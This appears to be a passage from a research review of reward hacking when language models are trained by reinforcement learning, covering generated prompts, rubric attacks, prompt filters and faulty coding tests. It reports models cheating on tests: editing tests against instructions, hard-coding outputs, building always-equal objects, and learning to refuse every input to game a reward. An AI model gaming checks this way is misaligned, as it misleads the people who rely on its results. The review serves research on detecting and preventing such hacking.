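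If the defending model trained only on harmful requests, it too could exploit its reward, by learning to trigger a refusal for every input. Zhang and colleagues added harmless questions with known answers and gave no reward for refusing them. This is a favourable case for widening the range of prompts the policy trains on, because the scores on the added prompts were reliable and directly penalised the exploit.

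Generators can also collapse onto a few kinds of prompt. In *Active Attacks* (2025), Yun, St-Charles and colleagues report that generators trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on the easiest ways to earn a high reward, even with methods designed to encourage variety. They periodically train the target model to respond properly to the prompts found so far, then reset the generator. Familiar prompts no longer earn a high reward, so the generator has to find other kinds. This restored much of the variety and added only 6% to the training time.

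### Generators paired with exact verifiers

Even when a verifier replaces the judge, a generator can be rewarded for questions that aren't worth asking, because the verifier checks only whether the answers are right. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The generator received a higher reward for harder theorems, provided the solver could sometimes prove them. Over a long run, more than 80% of its theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", which were often long and convoluted. These theorems met the difficulty target but did little to help the solver with the 3,323 theorems it was meant to prove.

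Bailey and colleagues then added a guide, a language model that scored each generated theorem for its simplicity and its relevance to an unsolved target. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward. The share of "or" conclusions stayed close to that of the target theorems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The researchers wrote the guide's instructions after reading theorems generated in a long test run, and told it to give lower scores to theorems with the faults they saw. If the generator started producing theorems with a new fault, someone might therefore have to inspect its theorems again.

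*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same drift towards artificial complexity with an algorithm that chooses new theorems to increase a measure of diversity. The measure compares neighbouring theorems in a network of related ones.

Rewarding difficulty has a more basic flaw. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that if the generator is rewarded most for questions solved at a particular rate, it may find a question with exactly that success rate whatever the solver does. For example, it could ask the solver to guess a number from 1 to 5 that a program has drawn at random. The solver succeeds 20% of the time and can never improve. The reward gap has the same weakness because six guesses include both a success and a failure 74% of the time, which makes the question look learnable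 even though the verifier makes no errors.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness directly. It computes the direction in which training on a generated task's solution would change the solver's weights, and the corresponding direction for a set of reference problems with known solutions. The generator's reward is the cosine similarity between the two. In a coding experiment with 32 maths problems as the reference set, this beat a reward for difficulty by 1.5 percentage points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on maths benchmarks. These benchmarks have checkable answers, so the gains are better evidence of a real improvement than a language model's preferences would be.

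The generator never saw those 32 problems. In a second experiment, on Lean theorems, it did see the seed theorem that served as its reference, and it learned to copy it. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies of their seeds, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

A filter on the tasks can matter more than the choice of reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short programs and predict their outputs. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% before training to between 67% and 71% under every reward they tried, including one based only on agreement among the model's own predictions. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward for predictions came from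 running the programs, because the pool had filled with programs whose output varied from run to run and the model had no stable answer to learn.

### Attacking the grading criteria before training

For open-ended requests, a generator may also have to write the grading criteria. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this mainly with medical tasks. The generator writes each request together with a rubric that lists how an answer gains or loses points. A judge then scores answers against the rubric. Before the policy trains on a task, a language model that can see the rubric writes an answer designed to be useless but score well. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.

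If the honest answer does not win by at least 0.20, the system revises the task and its rubric, up to twice. It keeps a new criterion only if that criterion favours the honest answer. It also adds the successful exploits to the instructions for writing later tasks. Nearly 99% of the generated tasks failed the first test. This figure measures vulnerability to a deliberate attack, not how often a policy would find the exploit by itself. A task would also count as a failure if the honest answer won by only 0.15.

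Dai and colleagues tested the policies on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. A language model still applied the rubrics, but because physicians wrote them, the test is closer to the true reward than a chatbot benchmark is. A 9-billion-parameter policy trained on generated tasks with unrevised rubrics scored 0.424. Improving the tasks and rubrics during training raised the score to 0.506, and adding the attacks raised it to 0.533.

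A 27-billion-parameter policy scored 0.374 before training, 0.392 after training with unrevised rubrics and 0.516 with the full method. Generated prompts alone therefore improved the larger model's score only slightly. The full method changed both the prompts and the rubrics, so its gain cannot be credited to the prompts.

The training runs also show that a wide gap can come from a faulty score. Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases in which the policy's highest-scoring answer to a prompt lost to a lower-scoring one in a comparison made without the rubric. In one case, a report on entering a new market treated the whole market as the firm's revenue, yet it scored 0.68 and the other answer scored 0.32. A creator that followed eva's rule would have written more prompts like this one because of the 0.36 gap, and training on the pair would have favoured the worse report.

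In about a third of the cases, the winning answer contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. Another 29% resulted from loose wording, such as a criterion that an answer could meet by mentioning a topic in passing. In 14%, the rubric was wrong, out of date or too narrow. Because the collection includes only failures, it does not show what share of wide gaps are errors.

On the 9-billion-parameter model's tasks, revising the rubrics cut the average score advantage of a new exploit over the honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. The rubrics were still exploitable. After the first repair during training, the attacking model found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

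## Experiments that add prompts and keep the reward model fixed

Adding prompts to a policy's training costs far less than collecting comparisons for its reward model, so developers would benefit if adding prompts alone reduced reward hacking. Results so far are mixed, partly because few experiments isolate the effect of the prompts.

### What a clean test holds constant

In a controlled experiment, two policies start from the same model and train against the same fixed reward model. One trains on prompts like those in the reward model's training data, and the other trains on a wider range. Both sets need the same number of prompts, and both runs need the same number of steps and answers per prompt. Otherwise the policy with the wider set might do better only because it trained for longer or on fewer repeated prompts.

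It also helps to train a third policy on new prompts about the same topics as the reward model's training prompts. If the reward model was trained on 5,000 cooking questions, the third policy would get 5,000 other cooking questions. A reward model may score responses to its training prompts more accurately than responses to similar unseen prompts, and including the third policy would separate this effect from that of new topics.

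The KL divergence is harder to hold constant, because matching its average can let the policy move further on the old prompts. It is safer to save each policy at many points during training and measure its divergence on a common set of test prompts. Gao and colleagues caution against using the divergence to compare different optimisation methods, so both runs should also use the same algorithm.

Experimenters then need to test each policy separately on kinds of prompt that appear in the reward model's training data and kinds that don't. In both tests, they record the reward model's score and the true reward for each answer to check for over-optimisation.

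A gold reward model can supply the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the judge, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. For this test, the gold model would also have to be reliable on the new topics.

### Five million more prompts at ByteDance

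The largest published experiment of this kind comes from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with one million prompts from public sources and human annotators, then collected five million more, mostly from open sources, on maths, coding, following instructions and creative writing. They did not generate any prompts with a language model and leave that to future work, although they consider it more promising than relying only on collected prompts.

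Verifiers scored the answers to some tasks, for example by running the policy's code. For the rest, a generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and returned a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The reference for a reasoning task was its known correct answer. For an open-ended task, the starting model generated several answers, and a Bradley–Terry reward model picked the best one as the reference.

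The extra prompts did not improve the policy. After training on all six million prompts, it scored 37.7 on ByteDance's own tests, the same as a policy trained on the original million. On test tasks outside the training distribution, it scored 39.0, compared with 40.5 for the other policy. Performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then gradually declined. Shen and colleagues found that the policy had learned to use syntactic patterns that raised the judge's score without improving the answers.

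They then found that the judge had scored the policy's answers above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, meaning that it preferred them to the references. This was suspicious because the references were either correct answers or the best of several attempts. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that a substantial portion were hacking the judge and were worse than the references. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

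The 90% figure is not a rate of hacking, because reinforcement learning is supposed to improve on the starting model, and a policy can beat a reference written by that model by giving a better response. Shen and colleagues do not report what share of the high scores were undeserved.

The result is consistent with the coverage bound, which loosens as the policy's prompts move away from the judge's data. But Shen and colleagues did not measure how far the new prompts were from that data. Most of the new prompts belonged to fields that the original million prompts already covered, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of adding more prompts rather than covering more fields.

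### Pre-PPO

Shen and colleagues' remedy was to keep only the new prompts on which the policy scored worst. They call the method Pre-PPO, after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used. The policy answers each new prompt and the judge scores the answer. The researchers then normalise the scores within each domain, because typical scores differ between, say, maths and creative writing, and a single cut-off would take too many prompts from low-scoring domains. They add the lowest-scoring 10%, about 500,000 prompts, to the original million and train the policy again.

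About 90% of the new prompts scored above parity, meaning that the judge preferred the policy's answer to the reference. Shen and colleagues argue that prompts like the remaining 10% or so are harder to learn from and harder to hack.

For the first 2,000 steps, the policy trained with Pre-PPO did about as well as one trained on the original prompts alone. The Pre-PPO policy then kept improving until step 4,000, while the other levelled off. The delay in Pre-PPO's advantage makes sense if its main benefit is to reduce reward hacking, which is most harmful late in training.

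Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave noticeably worse results than keeping the lowest-scoring 10%. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. Their inspection of the answers suggests, more specifically, that the larger sets did worse because they included higher-scoring prompts, on which hacking was more common. Comparing the lowest-scoring 10% with a random 10% would show how much the choice of prompts matters, but they do not report this comparison.

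The second change they tested was to train on coding prompts first, then add maths, and then add all the other prompts. The table gives results for their larger policy, which has about 150 billion parameters, on the harder of their two test sets.

| Training | Overall score | Tasks outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original million prompts | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| With Pre-PPO | 35.1 | 37.9 |
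| With Pre-PPO and early coding and maths | 35.4 | 37.1 |

Pre-PPO accounts for 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained overall, and its effect is largest on unfamiliar tasks. To save computing time, the researchers used the smaller policy, with about 25 billion parameters, to choose the prompts for both policies. The choice therefore did not depend on characteristics specific to one policy.

Human evaluators also preferred the combined method. The larger policy's score rose from 64.4 to 67.6, a difference that chance alone would produce about 1% of the time. This is the best evidence in the study that the true reward improved, because people don't overlook the same flaws as a language model. However, the evaluators compared the baseline only with the combined method, so their ratings do not show the effect of Pre-PPO alone. Hacking is a particular concern in creative writing because there is no correct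 reference. Scores for creative writing rose by 2.5 points, but that gain could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). The evaluators also noticed more problems with how the new policy's code displayed.

### How long each judge lasted

The different judges resisted hacking for different lengths of time.

| How answers were scored | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| Verifier | They improved throughout training |
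| Generative reward model with a correct reference | About step 2,800 |
| Generative reward model with a best-of-n reference, or a Bradley–Terry model | About step 2,100, followed by a decline |

This order is expected, since a judge that has the correct answer is harder to exploit. But each judge scored different tasks, so the comparison also reflects differences between the tasks. Creative writing might have less room for improvement than coding. The paper lists maths among the skills that rose and then fell, but elsewhere describes it as improving steadily.

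These differences explain the decision to start with coding and maths. Hacking on the open-ended tasks eventually forces developers to stop training or accept worse answers. If the policy has already learned most of what it can from the more reliable judges by then, developers give up less improvement by stopping.

Shen and colleagues also examined which prompts Pre-PPO removed. For each prompt, they took five answers and calculated the largest edit distance between any two, which is the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other. Without a correct reference, the judge gave different scores mainly to answers that looked very different. Verifiers, and the judge when given a correct reference, could give very different scores to nearly identical answers, as they should when one wrong digit makes a calculation wrong.

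Pre-PPO removed many creative-writing and role-play prompts whose answers differed widely. It also removed maths and logic prompts whose answers differed only slightly, and putting these back improved the results a little. So the benefit probably came from removing prompts scored by the weakest judge, and the method removed too many when it also discarded prompts that a better judge could score well. A developer who knows which judge scores each prompt might do better with a separate cut-off for each judge.

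### RIP

*R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a seemingly opposite rule. Its method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), keeps a prompt only if the worst answer to it scores well. *CoT-Self-Instruct* later used this kind of filter.

Yu and colleagues started with 20,000 prompts from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 64 answers to each, and ArmoRM, the judge in the main eva experiments, scored them. A prompt had to pass three tests:

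- Its lowest-scoring answer had to score above the median for such answers.
- That answer also had to be longer than the median.
- The gap between its highest and lowest scores had to be smaller than the median gap.

In total, 4,538 prompts passed all three tests. If the tests were independent, about an eighth, or 2,500, would have passed, so the tests partly overlap. The reasoning behind the tests is that an unclear prompt forces the model to guess what the user wants, and some guesses will be bad.

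The policy then trained with DPO on the best and worst answers to each remaining prompt. The table compares this way of choosing prompts with others. Language models judged the answers on all three benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

| Training prompts | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
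| WildChat, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, chosen for variety | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| WildChat, filtered by RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Self-Instruct, unfiltered | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| Self-Instruct, filtered by RIP | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |

RIP gave better results than unfiltered training with fewer than a quarter of the prompts. The answers were also slightly shorter, so longer answers do not explain the gain.

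Two other comparisons in the table concern the range of prompts. The unfiltered Self-Instruct prompts did about as well as the same number of human prompts, under the same judge and training procedure. But the generator produced them by imitating examples from WildChat, so they were not designed to cover anything new. Dropping prompts whose topic tags were already in the set, to increase variety, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by about 8 points and raised the other two results by 2 or 3. It also halved the number of prompts, so the effect of variety is hard to isolate.

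When Yu and colleagues applied only the tests for the worst answer's score and length, 81% of the generated prompts from Self-Instruct passed, compared with 34% of the human prompts from WildChat.

However, RIP also removes some legitimate kinds of prompt. For about 12% of the WildChat prompts, GPT-4 refused to answer on safety grounds in at least one of three attempts, and RIP removed all of these prompts. Refusals tend to be short and to score poorly, so the filter removes dangerous requests along with meaningless ones. The remaining prompts therefore do not train a policy to handle dangerous requests.

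### Why both rules can work

Pre-PPO's rule uses a comparison with a strong reference, while RIP's rule uses ArmoRM's score for the worst of 64 answers, with no reference. Because these scores differ, a prompt can satisfy both rules, as some invented prompts illustrate.

| Prompt | Worst answer | Typical answer compared with reference | RIP | Pre-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but demanding request | Scores well | Scores lower | Keeps | Keeps |
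| Meaningless fragment | Scores badly | Scores about the same | Drops | Drops |
| Story request where the judge overrates a stock style | Scores well | Scores higher | Keeps | Drops |
| Maths problem with a wrong reference answer | Scores badly | Scores lower | Drops | Keeps |

The fragment has a low absolute score because no good answer exists, but the reference answer is no better, so the two score about the same. The last two rows show how each rule depends on the judge. RIP keeps prompts on which the judge scores every answer too high. Pre-PPO removes many of those, but keeps prompts on which the judge scores good answers too low.

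The prompts and training methods also differed. GPT-4, which Yu and colleagues used to rate the WildChat prompts, classed almost a third as low-quality, so filtering out unusable prompts could help a lot. Shen and colleagues were worried about answers that scored too well.

DPO also gives RIP an advantage that does not carry over directly to PPO. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) notes that the size of a DPO update on a pair of answers is proportional to σ(−u), where u is the margin by which the policy already favours the better answer. This factor falls from 0.38 when u is 0.5 to 0.02 when u is 4, at which point the pair has almost no further effect. Policies quickly learn to favour a good answer over a terrible one, so a pair stays useful for longer if its worse answer is still reasonably good.

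RIP favors prompts with small gaps, whereas eva favors those with large ones. In the earlier example of the stock phrase, RIP would tend to drop the gardening prompts, so training would be less likely to reinforce the phrase. But if the policy already used the phrase in every gardening answer, the phrase would not widen the gap and so would not cause RIP to drop those prompts.

In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, ArmoRM scored the answers that determined which prompts to keep, labelled the training pairs, and scored the validation answers used to decide when to stop training. A consistent bias in ArmoRM could therefore affect all three steps, and the benchmarks' judges may have the same bias.

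RIP also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.2 to 34.6 with HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. On this dataset, the best version of the filter used only a minimum length for the worse answer. On the related dataset HelpSteer3, however, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that RIP-style filtering lowered average benchmark scores by 1.1 points for a Llama model and 0.7 for a Qwen model. The paper's explanation is that the size of a reward gap is a poor guide to the quality of a training pair if the judge often prefers the wrong answer.

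### The closest experiments to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have trained some policies on narrow prompts and others on a wider generated set, used the same narrow judge for both, and compared their true reward. The experiments on CoT-Self-Instruct and eva kept the judge fixed but measured results mainly on benchmarks scored by other language models. Several other studies cover parts of this comparison.

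Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, changed the policy's prompts while keeping the reward model and the number of prompts fixed. All the prompts were collected rather than generated. The first set contained 60,908 prompts from UltraFeedback. To make the second, they added 20,000 maths prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to the first, then drew 60,908 at random from the combined pool. They repeated the comparison with four reward models, which had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on comparisons from either UltraFeedback or a mixture of datasets. They averaged the scores over a wide range of benchmarks, including maths, coding, truthfulness and safety.

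| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | With maths and coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The new prompts lowered the average slightly in all four cases. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already diverse, so adding maths and coding mainly left fewer prompts for other tasks. With Llama 3 8B as the starting model instead and a 70-billion-parameter judge, the same kind of change lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues do not explain this much larger drop, which could be a training failure.

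In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Ivison and colleagues trained policies on 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, from various maths datasets, or from the training set of GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, both kinds of maths prompt led to lower GSM8K accuracy than UltraFeedback prompts did. With 70-billion-parameter reward models, GSM8K prompts helped considerably, and the best policy's accuracy rose from 46% before training to 62%. GSM8K has known answers, so these results do not depend on another model's judgement. They suggest that when the reward model is weak, training on relevant prompts can work less well than training on less relevant ones, probably because the reward model scores responses to unfamiliar prompts badly.

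The closest test with generated prompts is in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It uses a program that writes logic problems by working backwards from a conclusion, such as "all ALPHA are BETA". The program replaces the conclusion with two premises that imply it, then does the same to some of the premises until the proof has the desired number of steps. The problems use Greek letters and invented nouns so that the policy can't guess the answer from general knowledge.

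Li and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons from UltraFeedback and on answers to 6,587 of these logic problems. They then trained three policies against it, each on UltraFeedback prompts and a different set of logic problems. The first policy got the same 6,587 problems as the reward model, the second got 6,587 drawn from a larger pool of 20,000, and the third got the whole pool. They tested the policies on 2,000 problems of the same type, using a program to check the answers, and on other types of logic problems from five public benchmarks.

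| Logic problems for the policy | Same type of problem | Average on other logic tests |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's own 6,587 | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| 6,587 from the larger pool | 67.6% | 47.8% |
| All 20,000 | 75.9% | 42.3% |

The results were slightly worse when the reward model's training problems were replaced with others of the same kind. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward model scores problems it was trained on more accurately. But with 2,000 test problems, a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

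The larger set had a clearer effect, raising scores on the generated type of problem by 6 points and lowering them on the other tests by almost 7. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because the third policy trained for longer and on a higher proportion of logic problems. The new problems all had the same form, so they added little breadth to the prompts.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on random rewards between 0 and 1, so the judge provided no information. One set of runs used 10,000 varied prompts and the other used 100 maths prompts. Training on the varied prompts made the policy's word choices more random and reduced its abilities. Training on the maths prompts could improve performance in maths if the model already tended to answer correctly.

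Clay and colleagues attribute this to the policy sampling its most likely answers most often, which means that random rewards reinforce those answers most often. Those answers are usually right on a narrow set of problems that the model can already solve, but on a broad set the random rewards reinforce all kinds of arbitrary behaviour. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the two sets also differed a hundredfold in size, and a real judge is seldom as bad as random rewards. Still, it shows that a poor reward signal can damage more of a model's behaviour when the prompts are more varied.

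Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies on a mixture of chat, maths and coding prompts. Performance improved quickly at first, but further data brought only marginal gains even though the reward kept rising. They recommend a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy and as much varied data as possible for the reward model.

Generated prompts can give disappointing results even when the scoring is exact. In a student project at Stanford, a policy with 0.5 billion parameters learned to solve Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. A language model generated new puzzles and a solver discarded the impossible ones, leaving 603. The students trained one policy on real puzzles alone and others on an equal mixture of real and generated ones.

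On 50 real test puzzles, the policy trained with the language model's puzzles succeeded on 43.0% of single attempts, compared with 43.1% for the policy trained on real puzzles alone. With 16 attempts at each puzzle, they solved 74% and 78% of the puzzles, respectively. The policy trained with puzzles made from random numbers succeeded on 39.1% of single attempts and solved 76% of the puzzles with 16 attempts. Repeated short runs varied by about 2 points on single attempts, so these results show no reliable benefit from either kind of generated puzzle.

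A verifier scored every answer, so errors in a learned judge cannot explain the result. The language model's puzzles may have been too uniform, since it often produced tidy sets of numbers such as 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a target of 6. It also generated them without regard to what the policy could already do. In a separate experiment with different training settings, the students selected from about 490,000 real puzzles instead of generating new ones, favouring the difficulty level at which the policy succeeded about 40% of the time. This raised the policy's single-attempt success rate from 44.6% to 49.1%.

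## Synthetic tasks whose faults reward cheating

A verifier scores answers against the tests or reference answers that come with each task. When a language model writes these as well as the task, its mistakes affect scoring, and cheating can earn a higher score than solving the task.

### A test that pays only the cheat

Suppose a generator writes a task asking for a function that computes the median, the middle value of a list. For a list with an even number of entries, the median is the average of the middle two. The generator adds three tests.

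| Input | Output the test requires | True median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5, 1, 9, 7 | 7 | 6 |

The third test is wrong. A correct function returns 6 and fails it, but a function with an extra line that returns 7 only for that list passes all the tests.

Many developers train on such tasks with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the policy writes eight functions, seven correct and one with the extra line, and the verifier gives 1 point for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. Only the function with the extra line passes, so the average is 0.125. That function scores 0.875 above the average and each correct function scores 0.125 below it, so training makes the cheat more likely and the correct solutions less likely. If the third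 test were corrected to 6, the correct functions would score above the average and the cheat below it.

If none of the eight functions cheats, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task. But a policy that cheats 1% of the time will produce at least one cheat in about 8% of groups of eight, and each cheat it produces makes it more likely to cheat again after training. Giving partial credit for each test passed helps a little, because correct functions then score 2/3 and broken ones score less, but functions that cheat still score highest.

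If two tests require different outputs for the same list, a function whose output depends only on the list can't pass both, but one that counts its calls can. If every test list is already in order, a function that returns its input unchanged passes just as a correct one does, so training doesn't discourage it. A task with perfect tests can also be too hard, for example because of a strict time limit. A function that stores the expected outputs may then be the only one in the group to pass.

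### Impossible coding tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately introduced such faults to measure how often finished models cheat. They took 103 algorithm problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes the required output of a single test. In one problem, the correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that contradicts it. In both versions, any program that passes must violate the specification, so every pass can be counted as cheating without further judgment.

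GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote special cases for the test inputs. In one task, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeeded.

The instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and report any faulty test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 end the task by asking for human help cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

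Some 2026 models still cheat often. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5 on the LiveCodeBench tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) introduced 20 simpler tasks of the same kind. In one, the model must write a function that recognises palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test requires the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did. Sonnet's different results in the two studies suggest that a model's cheating rate depends heavily on the tasks and instructions.

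Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Some of the cheating may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of conflicting instructions. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models they tried cheated in 280 attempts. But adding this sentence does not make a faulty task usable for reinforcement learning, because an answer that follows the specification still scores 0.

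Faulty tasks reward cheating, but a model still has to find the cheat and repeat it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 LiveCodeBench problems with incorrect tests. Their system prompt hinted at available cheats, such as ending the program before any test runs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated in nearly 100% of its answers by the end of training, after only 24 steps. The hints probably sped this up. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but had more trouble than expected getting models to learn to cheat (*Investigating reward hacking*). They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another.

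### How difficulty changes the incentive

The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from an AI company, varied the difficulty of a task while leaving the reward for cheating the same. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas", and a program checked whether it had followed them. The score also included a hidden bonus for the word "silver", which had nothing to do with the task and which the prompts never mentioned:

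score = (1 − w) × task score + w × bonus,

where w is the bonus's weight. The bonus is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, so measuring the hack requires no judgement. The table shows how many training steps passed before half of the texts contained the word.

| How the program scored the rules | Task score during training | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| All rules or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
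| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the task was too hard to make progress on, and slowest when the policy could improve gradually. Tasks that were too easy fell in between. Prime Intellect attributes this to the task and the bonus competing for influence over each update. If all the texts score the same on the task, every difference in their rewards comes from the bonus for the word.

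Common versions of GRPO strengthen this effect by dividing the difference between each text's score and the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the word adds 0.1 points and appears in a tenth of the texts. If the task scores are all equal, texts with the word lead the others by 3.3 after the division. If the task scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lead is only 0.5.

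Two attempts to block the hack backfired. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which appears in "silver". This made the task harder, since many ordinary words also contain a "v", and the model used "silver" even more readily. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours also sped up the hack, from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The instruction may have made related words more likely by mentioning the subject.

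A hack that is rare at the start spreads more slowly but can still become common. In a separate set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% in 100 steps. This fits Shang and colleagues' theoretical result that errors on very unlikely answers do little harm in a short run but can matter in a long one.

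Prime Intellect gives one figure for each condition, with no margin of error, so small differences such as 47 steps against 51 mean little. The model could earn the bonus while doing the task properly, but with a faulty coding test it has to choose between cheating and solving the problem, so difficulty may matter even more there.

Evidence from larger models partly supports this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on 20 tasks and found that more of them tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. In *ImpossibleBench*, however, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible. No honest program could pass any of the altered tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, so honesty earned no more reward on easy tasks than on hard ones. But the harder tasks could still require a model to understand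 more of the software before it could cheat.

### Running a known good solution

The most direct check on a generated coding task is to run two programs against its tests. A solution known to be correct should pass, and a program that does nothing should fail. A correct median function would have failed the third test, revealing the fault. Zhong and colleagues used a version of this check to confirm that their altered SWE-bench tasks were impossible. They discarded any task whose tests passed with either the original repair or no change. The language model told to break the tests had sometimes failed to do so, and the check removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

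They could not run the check on the LiveCodeBench problems, which had no standard solutions, and a newly generated task usually has none either. The generator can write a solution, but if it treats the median of an even-length list as the larger of the two middle values, its solution and its test will contain the same mistake, and the solution will pass.

Developers can also check whether any strong model solves the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a revised benchmark of 642 coding tasks and treats them all as confirmed solvable because at least one leading model solved each. That inference holds only if the models passed honestly, and the models in *ImpossibleBench* passed many tasks that had no honest solution. The revision also fixed a fault in the grading program, which could not install its hidden tests when the agent had edited one of the same files. Two models had lost 44 runs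 because of this fault.

### Comparing answers

For maths and science questions, a developer can compare several answers instead of running code. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu and colleagues had the generator reason through each new question and write a reference answer along with it. A language model then answered the question several times. If its most common answer differed from the reference, they discarded the question, because either the reference was wrong or the question was too hard.

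They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on the remaining questions with GRPO and a verifier. The table compares this answer-consistency check with two other filters. Accuracy is averaged over four maths and science benchmarks with known answers.

| Filter | Questions left | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| At least half of the answers agree | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| The lowest reward-model score is high enough (RIP) | 2,419 | 56.2% |
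| The most common answer matches the reference | 2,926 | 57.2% |

The check removed 41% of the questions and still raised accuracy by 4.2 points. With 10,000 questions that passed the check, accuracy reached 58.7%. Yu and colleagues argue that the reference adds information to a vote because the generator wrote it while constructing the question and could use the steps of that construction. The benchmarks measure skill, so they do not show how much of the gain came from removing wrong references rather than questions that were too hard.

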